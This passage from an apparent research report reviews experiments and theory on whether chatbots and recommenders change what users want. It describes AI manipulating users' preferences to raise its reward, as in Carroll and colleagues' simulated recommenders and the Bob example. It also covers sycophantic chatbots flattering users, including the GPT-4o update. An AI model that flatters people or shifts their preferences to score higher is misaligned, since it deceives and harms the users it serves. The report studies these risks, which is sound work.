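Researchers can assign people to different AI systems at random, which they couldn't do with East and West German upbringings. Several teams have run such experiments, each lasting days or weeks. Nearly all of them studied chatbots that people talk to about their lives, so the results are mostly about what people want from AI and from each other. They are only indirect evidence about whether a planner could get councillors to want roads.

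### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All versions of the chatbot used the same underlying language model, but they ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, described experiences they could not have had and confided in the user. To produce the different versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behaviour, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations.

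After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. People never found the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful.

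Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Yet participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, especially by the warmer versions. They resemble the man who enjoys his playlist less but becomes less willing to give it up. However, sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the increase may partly reflect the end of the study.

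Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior. At the end of the month-long trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and came back a month later, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Within the month-long trial, the warm versions of the chatbot as a group did not produce clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

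Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, those who used relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored 5.8 points higher than those who used relationship-avoiding ones, adjusting for their initial answers. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points. In the parallel study, the chatbot's style had no detectable effect a month after the single conversation. Repetition therefore seems to matter, but finding an effect in one study and not detecting one in the other is weak evidence that the effects differ.

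This is the closest the trial comes to showing a change in what people want, but new beliefs could explain much of it. Participants with the warm versions moved about 14 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. Someone who has always wanted company and now believes a chatbot can provide it will seek out chatbots more often without wanting anything new. The researchers also asked about intentions at the end of the month but did not check whether they lasted.

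Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. For 45 percent, liking and sadness at parting rose together. For 23 percent, sadness rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this second pattern. Some people will be in that group only because of random variation in their ratings, so the one-in-23 estimate, which compares the two versions, is more informative than the 23 percent.

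Using relationship-seeking AI for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The warm versions did best in single conversations, and companies typically train chatbots on ratings from single conversations. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that such training misses effects that build up over time.

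### Who people would rather confide in

Kirk and colleagues measured intentions on a scale, whereas Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between partners in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of preference. After talking by text message for five minutes, participants chose a partner for the next time.

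Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Those who had talked to an AI were more likely to choose one whether they had originally asked for an AI or a human.

Most of the gap in preference for AI came from the people who talked to a human, among whom the share choosing AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. Judging by the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68 percent of the people who spent five minutes talking to an AI had asked for one in the first place, so their preference hardly moved overall. The experiments show that people lean towards whichever partner they have just tried, and here the shift towards humans was larger.

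Learning could explain much of this. People who talked to an AI found it much more supportive than they had expected (d = 0.91), and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). Both groups may have wanted a sympathetic, nonjudgmental listener all along and changed their minds only about where to find one.

Shi and colleagues used a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to its chatbot, ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day. One group received personal topics, another received non-personal ones, and a third talked about anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants were asked separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to talk about personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

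| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall changes are small by the usual standard (d = 0.12 for each), but the groups differed. The trial had no group without AI, so the comparison is the non-personal group, whose members also used ChatGPT every day and whose choices barely changed. After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and a little over twice as high in the open-ended group. Daily use evidently made people want AI as a confidant only if they used it as one or were at least free to.

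This fits the earlier finding that a default's influence is harder to detect when the next choice is of a different kind. If the same is true of planners, a council that relies on one for its budget every autumn might come to want one for that task, but perhaps not for others.

The result has some weaknesses. At the start, 31.6 percent of one group and 20.2 percent of another were already willing to choose an AI, though the analysis adjusts for this difference. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the final analysis, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot every day were presumably among the first to drop out. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody recorded whom participants turned to in their daily lives.

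Fang and colleagues analysed other outcomes of the same trial, including loneliness and time spent with other people. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), their updated report found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial did not randomly assign how much they used it, so unhappy people may have talked to it longer.

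### Does agreeable AI make other people less satisfying?

A trial of flattering chatbots offers some evidence that using AI might change what people want from things unrelated to AI, which would be more worrying than if it only made them want more AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks. One chatbot was sycophantic, affirming whatever the user thought; one set out several perspectives without taking sides; and one challenged the user's reasoning. The fourth group used no assigned chatbot.

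Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains part of the drop in satisfaction, because friends and relatives seem less special when a chatbot seems to understand someone almost as well as they do.

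If that is right, the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends. That would be closer to a change of preference than a new fondness for chatbots would be, because it affects something outside the conversation. But the difference was only a fifth of a point, on a measure preregistered as exploratory. The group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys on social satisfaction, so the result compares a flattering AI with a neutral one and does not show how either compares with using no AI.

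The three-week trial also measured how inclined participants were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. They still preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and stayed about the same size. This is mildly reassuring about decades of use, since an effect that reaches its full size within days may never grow much larger. But three weeks is too short to be sure, and people with the sycophantic chatbot did feel better understood with each session, although the chatbot kept no record of earlier ones.

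People may also choose sycophantic chatbots for themselves. In another experiment, 500 participants tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

A planner that knows a council well might be more likely to change what the council wants than one that treats every town alike. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalised chatbots have larger effects. Over five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for one group, answers to a long questionnaire about the person's life and character for another, and no personal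 information for a third.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful. Personalisation made no difference to these trends, and after the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than people with the ordinary one. In the month-long UK trial, access to past conversations likewise had little effect on most outcomes. So far, repetition has mattered more than personalisation, though five days or four weeks may be too short for a stock of personal information to become powerful.

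Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people felt seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. Over the five days, comfort fell in the groups whose chatbot was ordinary or drew on past conversations, but held steady in the questionnaire group. The researchers suggest that people see a chatbot working from a file of facts as a machine, so it doesn't compete with a friend, whereas one that continues yesterday's conversation does. That wouldn't explain why comfort fell with the ordinary chatbot, which had no access to previous days. Every group used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Thinking about strained friendships for five days could make people warier of asking a friend for advice.

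### Stated wishes after two years

All these trials tested for change over a few weeks. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the longest record of what individuals want from AI, found mostly stable preferences. It followed up with 530 people from 52 countries who had described in 2023, in two to five sentences of their own, how they wanted AI models to behave. By the follow-up, the share who used such models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4 to 2.1 percent. Three quarters were using AI more often.

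When the researchers showed participants their old statements, 92 percent agreed that they still reflected their preferences. Participants could also edit the statements, and 53 percent left them unchanged. If heavy use readily changed what people want from AI, their preferences should have changed more over two years in which daily use rose sixfold.

There are reasons to discount this a little. People like to appear consistent, and agreeing with their own words takes less effort than rethinking them. A stricter test would have had participants write new statements before seeing their old ones. The 47 percent who made edits changed about 120 characters on average, which is a fair amount in a statement of a few sentences. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again, and those with settled views about AI may have been more willing to return.

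Kirk and colleagues also sorted the wishes in the statements by theme. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 percent. Personalisation became a standard feature of AI services over the same period. This pattern would appear if people come to want what AI offers, but also if they had just learned that such guidance was possible. Comparing people whose AI use rose sharply with people whose use barely changed would help separate AI's influence from everything else that happened in those two years.

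The statements were also about how AI models behave. A person could keep wanting honest and impartial answers for twenty years while those answers gradually changed their views on how to spend an evening or run a town.

The other long follow-up began with a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked 89 people to use an AI chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, in social and emotional situations such as talking through a personal struggle. Another 60 people carried on as normal. By the end, the first group reported more attachment to AI, though neither group reported more dependence on it. A year later, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the participants again. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no significant difference between the two groups in attitudes to AI, dependence, reasons for using it, loneliness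 or any of several other measures.

The simplest reading is that the effects of the five-week intervention faded, as the estimates for grocery brands would predict. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and many of the effects in the larger trials are closer to a fifth. Participants were also free to use AI during the intervening year, which could have made the groups more alike even if the original effect would otherwise have lasted.

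People's motives for using AI were fairly stable too. Those who turned to AI for company, escape, entertainment or practical help more than others did in 2024 tended to do so again in 2025 (a correlation of 0.75). This correlation reflects how people compared with one another, so it would be just as high if everyone's motives had strengthened by the same amount.

### When AI supplies the options or the goals

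A chatbot that recommends products or plans resembles the council's planner more than a chatbot that listens to people's troubles does. As *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out, a shop or a search engine chooses from an existing stock, but a language model can make up a short list on the spot. Nobody has decided beforehand which brands will appear on that list, and there is no fixed stock to inspect.

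The wording that accompanies such a list can influence choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 529 participants in all, that kept the recommended options the same and varied only how AI-written explanations described the sustainable one. Stating plainly that it was sustainable left choices at the level of chance. Describing the good it would do, or mentioning that other people choose it, roughly doubled the odds that participants picked it, which would raise a share of one half to about two thirds. These descriptions also made the choice feel easier, and participants were just as satisfied with what they had chosen. The experiments measured immediate choices, so they demonstrate a familiar framing effect, now produced by AI that can write a different explanation for every customer.

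As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people choose repeatedly from sets of options drawn up by AI and then tested what they choose without one. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) used a similar sequence to study creativity. Some participants saw lists of AI-generated ideas for several rounds and then had to come up with ideas alone, because of a worry that people might keep producing similar ideas after they stopped using the AI. A short version of the missing experiment could replace the ideas with options and the final round with an unaided choice.

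In an experiment reported in *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), 470 people either wrote their own personal goals or had a language model write them. The AI-written goals scored higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals. But the people who received them felt less ownership of their goals, considered them less important and were far less likely to have acted on them two weeks later.

So people do not readily adopt a goal just because an AI wrote it for them. This fits the holiday experiments, in which people's ratings rose only after choices they believed were their own. The result might be very different if an AI drafted three goals and asked the person to pick one, but nobody seems to have tried this.

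AI can help people pursue goals that they settle on in conversation. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) gave some of their 517 participants an AI career coach, others a written questionnaire on much the same topics, and the rest no support. After two weeks, the coached group had made more progress than the group with no support (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. The coach added a feeling of being accountable to someone. The researchers found no sign that it worked by helping people choose goals that suited them better.

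### A trial of option sets over years

The longest randomised period of AI use in these studies is five weeks, and the only follow-up a year later was small. The trials vary how a chatbot talks, what it talks about or what information it has stored about its user. None varies the options people choose from over years, so none can show whether such choices change what people want.

A trial that could show whether AI framing changes what people want would need a choice that people make often, that affects their lives and that most of them have no fixed view about, such as where to go at the weekend. Suppose an AI planner offers each participant three outings every week for Saturday, all at the same price and likely to suit them. Some are sociable, such as a choir or a team game, and others are quiet, such as a museum or a walk by a river. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one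 of five groups for the whole trial.

| Group | What the planner does each week |
|---|---|
| Sociable lean | Lists a sociable outing first and labels it "recommended" |
| Quiet lean | Lists a quiet outing first and labels it "recommended" |
| No lean | Lists the same kinds of outing in random order, without a label |
| No choice | Books the outing that a matched person in one of the first two groups chose |
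| No planner | Nothing; participants plan their own Saturdays |

The main comparison is between the first two groups. Both use the same AI equally often and have the same reasons to grow fond of it, so a lasting difference in the outings they want must come from the direction of the planner's bias. The group without a planner shows how people's tastes would have changed anyway as they grew older, had children or moved house. The no-choice group goes on the same outings as people who chose them, which separates the effect of choosing an outing from the effect of going on it. A second version of the trial could leave sociable outings off some people's lists, as the imaginary summary sheet left out places to meet.

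Once a year, everyone would choose several real outings without the planner, from a randomly ordered list giving the same kinds of facts about each. They would also make a kind of choice the planner had never helped with, such as dividing a donation between a community hall and a nature reserve. If the planner's bias had changed only their Saturday routine, both groups should divide the donation the same way.

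People who have spent forty Saturdays at choirs will know more about choirs than about riverside walks, and could prefer choirs for that reason alone. To test for this, the researchers would take the planner away from a random part of each group after one year, three years and ten years. Half of those who lost it would then spend two months on a fixed mix of both kinds of outing, so that they all had recent experience of each, before choosing freely again. The researchers would keep testing them for years afterwards. An effect that disappeared with the planner would be bias. An effect that survived the planner's removal but not the two months of mixed outings would probably come from knowledge or familiarity. Only a difference that outlasted both would be good evidence of a changed preference.

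The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold for significance, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, like the ones in the sycophancy trial, requires about 390 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. If 5 percent of participants drop out each year, 60 percent remain after ten years and 21 percent after thirty. To detect an effect of 0.1, each group would then have to start with about 2,600 people for a ten-year comparison and 7,300 for a thirty-year one. That dropout rate is optimistic, since the UK trial lost 11 percent of its participants in four weeks. The tests after the planner's removal would include only the people who had lost it, so the study would have to start with even more people.

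The trial would face other difficulties besides size. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that people behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that those willing to take part may not be typical. The trial could survey some participants much less often than others to see whether the surveys themselves had an effect. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend asking for consent repeatedly, because a person who signs a form at 25 can't foresee what they will be comfortable sharing at 40. Participants could agree at the start that their planner might favour some outings, without learning which ones, and could leave whenever they liked. Using only harmless outings would make it easier to defend not telling participants which ones the planner favours, but would reveal less about choices with higher stakes.

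The AI model underlying the planner would also become obsolete many times, but the researchers could replace it for all groups at once and keep only the lean constant. The trial could not measure what happens when a whole town's planners lean the same way, because each participant would have friends and neighbours outside the trial. Measuring that would require introducing planners town by town.

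The first useful results would arrive long before the thirtieth year. If people who lost the planner after three years made similar choices whichever kind of outing it had favored, in a trial large enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, any large effect at thirty years would have to develop almost entirely after the third year. If the two groups still chose differently two years after losing the planner, with the same facts and recent experience of both kinds of outing, that would be the first direct evidence that AI-framed choices had changed what people want.

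## Does an AI gain by changing what its users want?

In the trial of Saturday outings, researchers would decide which way each planner leans, but outside experiments a lean can come from training without anyone having chosen it. A recommender, which picks songs, videos or posts for people, learns from their choices among options it selected itself, so small accidents in what it offers can grow. Training may also give it a higher score when users' preferences change in ways that make them easier to please. "Gain" here means only that higher score, so an AI can gain from changing people without intending anything.

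### A loop that nobody designed

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reduce the loop to one equation. They treat a person's preferences as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, in a space whose directions stand for features such as genre. All the arrows have length 1. The person's rating of an item is p · q, which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the preferences move:

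new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how sensitive the person is to a recommendation. Their preferences move towards a recommended item they like and further away from one they dislike.

Suppose a listener's taste is 0.50 for jazz and 0.87 for folk, and a music service recommends only jazz. She rates the first track 0.50. If η is 0.1, her taste for jazz rises to 0.55, and rescaling the arrow leaves her at 0.54 for jazz and 0.84 for folk. After ten tracks her tastes are 0.83 and 0.56. After thirty they are 0.995 and 0.10, and she gives jazz almost perfect ratings even though she started out preferring folk.

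The service never had to learn that she preferred folk. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, under this equation, repeating any item a person likes even slightly will eventually align their preferences with it. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long the service runs. A crude rule does nearly as well. The service tries one of two opposed items for a while, keeps it if the ratings average above zero, and otherwise switches to the other. If real people's preferences change in a similar way, excellent ratings are weak evidence that a recommender has found what they already wanted.

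Variety in taste can disappear too. If the service gives every listener the item nearest to their taste, and there are fewer items than listeners, listeners who start near the same item end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse".

Their remedy is to recommend a random mixture of items. Repeatedly recommending even the single item closest to a person's taste gradually shifts their preferences towards it. Items on different sides of that taste shift preferences in opposing directions, so the right proportions keep them roughly stable. The method requires a varied enough catalogue and a good estimate of the person's original taste. The proof also assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time.

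All of this follows from an equation that Dean and Morgenstern assume but do not test. They note that people who get bored with similar items would produce the opposite loop. The speed at which tastes change, η, is also a guess. If η were 0.001 instead of 0.1, thirty jazz tracks would raise the listener's taste for jazz only from 0.50 to 0.51.

### When the recommender changes and the user may not

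A short-video platform ran a campaign to get users to go to bed, boosting videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared users whom the platform had randomly assigned to the campaign with users it had left out. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

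Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because these users rarely saw any, they had few chances to show their interest. The campaign gave them those chances, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept recommending related videos.

Luo and colleagues argue that people already had a taste for celebrities and that the recommender learned about it during the campaign. Someone who saw only the viewing records might conclude instead that the campaign had created a lasting taste. Because the study measured viewing and not liking, the week of celebrity videos may also have created some new interest. A planner that retrains on the imaginary council's votes could mislead an observer in the same way. After one unusual autumn it might draw up different plans, and the council would then vote differently even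 if no councillor's preferences had changed.

A recommender can also move away from what people want while their preferences stay fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once one of those songs is playing, she tends to keep listening, and the service maximises listening time. Suppose she would listen to the singer for an hour and to calm music for half an hour. She has to refuse the singer more than half the time before the service gets more listening time by recommending calm music, and each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed.

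In Shirali's model, that sacrifice is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the rest get what suits the service. Adding a button that does nothing except take a little effort to press makes it much easier for users to steer the service, because they can signal that they don't want something without having to give it up. The model therefore offers another explanation for why a person might spend years listening to what a service promotes. She may still want calm music but find it too much trouble to get.

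### Switching a feed on and off

The best recent field evidence on feeds comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, with posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

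Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Those switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification, hostility between parties and wellbeing did not detectably change.

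Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that comparison had about three times as many participants. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not detectably change political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm's influence may last after it is switched off, whereas researchers had often taken the 2020 result as a sign that feeds have little political influence.

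The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. A smaller group let the researchers record their feeds. In that group, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have removed the algorithm's influence on what they saw.

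This complicates the test of removing the frame. If a council stopped using its planner but kept the planner's shortlist of contractors, its votes could keep leaning towards roads even if the councillors themselves had not changed lastingly. The posts also carried news and arguments, so some of the shift on X was probably a change in beliefs. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The people who switched it on had earlier chosen to avoid it, while most of those who switched it off had kept the default, and the two groups may respond differently to a feed for reasons the researchers could not measure.

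Another experiment on X moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in users' feeds. This did affect hostility between parties, so the content of a feed can affect even attitudes that X's own algorithm did not change.

X's algorithm also raised engagement, by 0.14 standard deviations among users who switched it on. But the experiment does not show whether they became more engaged because their opinions changed. If so, the algorithm gained engagement by changing their opinions.

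### A higher score for a changed user

The argument that recommenders have an incentive to change people took its present form in two papers, from 2022 and 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote both, had given similar warnings earlier, as had others.

Older recommender systems tried to predict what a user would like next, but newer ones often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. The reward can cover a whole series of recommendations. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them click more readily. A series of recommendations that moves users towards those preferences can therefore produce more total reward.

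Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The users shifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to serve well. This rule was adapted from the theory of chosen preferences, which was illustrated earlier by the councillor offered a new worldview. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that maximised engagement over ten rounds. The table gives the average total engagement score, first by users' preferences at each moment and then by two other standards.

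| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best on engagement, the standard companies usually measure. It did worse than the short-sighted one when judged by users' original preferences, or by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations serve here as a rough inaction baseline, meaning how preferences would have developed had the AI done nothing. The last row adds a penalty for serving those other preferences poorly, which reduced engagement somewhat but greatly improved both of the other scores.

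Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to produce the incentive. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which rewarded the recommender for moving users toward those preferences. They acknowledge that real settings may lack this property. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The simulation shows that the incentive can operate, but not how often it does.

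### A user's judgment as something the AI can alter

Most methods for training AI assume that the reward function, the rule that scores what the AI does, stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a five-part model in which the rule can change, including through the AI's own actions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the council example |
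|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | The town's budget, roads and buildings |
| Θ | Possible states of mind of the user | Putting places to meet first, or roads first |
| A | Actions open to the AI | The sets of plans it can present |
| T | How likely each next state of the world and of mind is, given the current ones and the AI's action | How a set of plans changes the budget and the councillors |
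| R_θ | The score that a user in state of mind θ gives to what happens | How satisfied the council is |

In this model, a person's state of mind θ includes anything that affects their evaluations, so it covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An AI could "influence the reward" just by making a user more cheerful. This report is about changes in what people want, so the model's conclusions apply here only when that is what changes.

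To decide what counts as influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's strategy, π, with a strategy of doing nothing, π_noop. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of states of mind that the user passes through. The AI influences the user if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An AI's strategy influences a user if it makes the user's states of mind likely to develop differently from how they would have without the AI. An objective creates an influence incentive if every strategy that maximises it does this. If even one of the best strategies leaves the user's development unchanged, there is no incentive. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a successful tutor would usually meet it.

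### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Doing nothing after that lets him return to his original state of mind.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them at each moment:

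U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summing over steps t = 0 to H − 1

Here s_t and θ_t are the state of the world and Bob's state of mind at step t, a_t is the AI's action, and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. RT stands for "real-time". If doing nothing scores 0, showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

That is −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Over three or more steps, the best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though the original Bob would have objected to every exposure.

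The numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because the loss happens only once and the gain recurs. If the first exposure caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, influence would still produce a net gain from the twelfth step onward.

Bob's preferences have not changed under the definition used for the council, because he goes back to normal as soon as the AI stops. The incentive still exists, because an AI whose users recovered overnight would have to keep influencing them, and training on this objective would favour doing so.

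### How long a horizon is long enough?

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users whose change is permanent. It applies when nothing happens by chance and there are finitely many states and two possible reward functions, the original and the altered one. The AI must also be able to reach a state in which a particular action switches the user to the altered reward function.

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The theorem compares two averages. One is what some strategy π can earn after the switch, starting from the state s′ that follows it with the altered reward function θ′. The other is the most that any strategy can earn if it never causes the switch, starting from the initial state s₀ with the original reward function θ. If

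r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(never switching, s₀, θ) > ε

for a positive margin ε, then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. The reason is the same as in Bob's case. Causing the switch may cost something, but the cost is finite, and an advantage at every later step will eventually exceed it.

A planner that maximised a council's satisfaction would be in this position if a roads-minded council were easier to please. Suppose a council that prioritises places to meet would give the planner 6 out of 10 every year. Turning it into a roads council takes five years of unpopular plans that score 4 a year, and then satisfaction settles at 8. Over H years, leaving the council alone scores 6H. Changing it scores 20 for the first five years and 8 for each year after that, or 8H − 20 in total. The two strategies tie at ten years. Over thirty years, changing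 the council scores 220 and leaving it alone scores 180.

The theorem assumes that people become easier to please when their preferences change, and nobody has measured whether this is true of town councils. The theorem also concerns the best possible strategy, which training may never find, because an AI that never tries five years of unpopular plans can't discover that they work better in the long run.

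### Why a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive

One remedy is to train AI on immediate results only. An AI gains nothing from changing what Bob wants if only the next one or two steps count. This training also rules out strategies that take many steps, such as slowly teaching someone a new outlook.

But some influence raises an AI's score at first and lowers it later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait initially scores higher than an honest recommendation, then leaves the user disillusioned and less responsive. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period will avoid it because the user's loss of trust lowers its score. YouTube became interested in longer horizons partly because it wanted to avoid clickbait.

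Disillusion with a website is mostly a change in belief, so we learn less about what people want from this example than from Bob's. The general point still applies to preferences, because a short horizon leaves out any harm that comes after it ends.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, led the chatbot to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is unknown whether a few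 days of flattery changed what anyone wanted.

### Serving the person someone used to be

If the trouble is that an AI can raise its score by changing the judge, one might fix the judge. The AI would then maximise the scores that the user's original self would give, whatever the user later thinks:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), with IR for "initial reward"

This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI's best strategy is to keep showing him such material, and to win him back if he happens to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the judgments of a new client, Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits after Charlie might otherwise have begun to question them. Periodically asking users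 for new judgments may not help, because someone whose views the AI has preserved will ask for more of the same.

An AI can also change a person's preferences by serving the original ones. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The assistant has no incentive to make Derek hate poetry, but helping him live the life he wanted changes his preferences.

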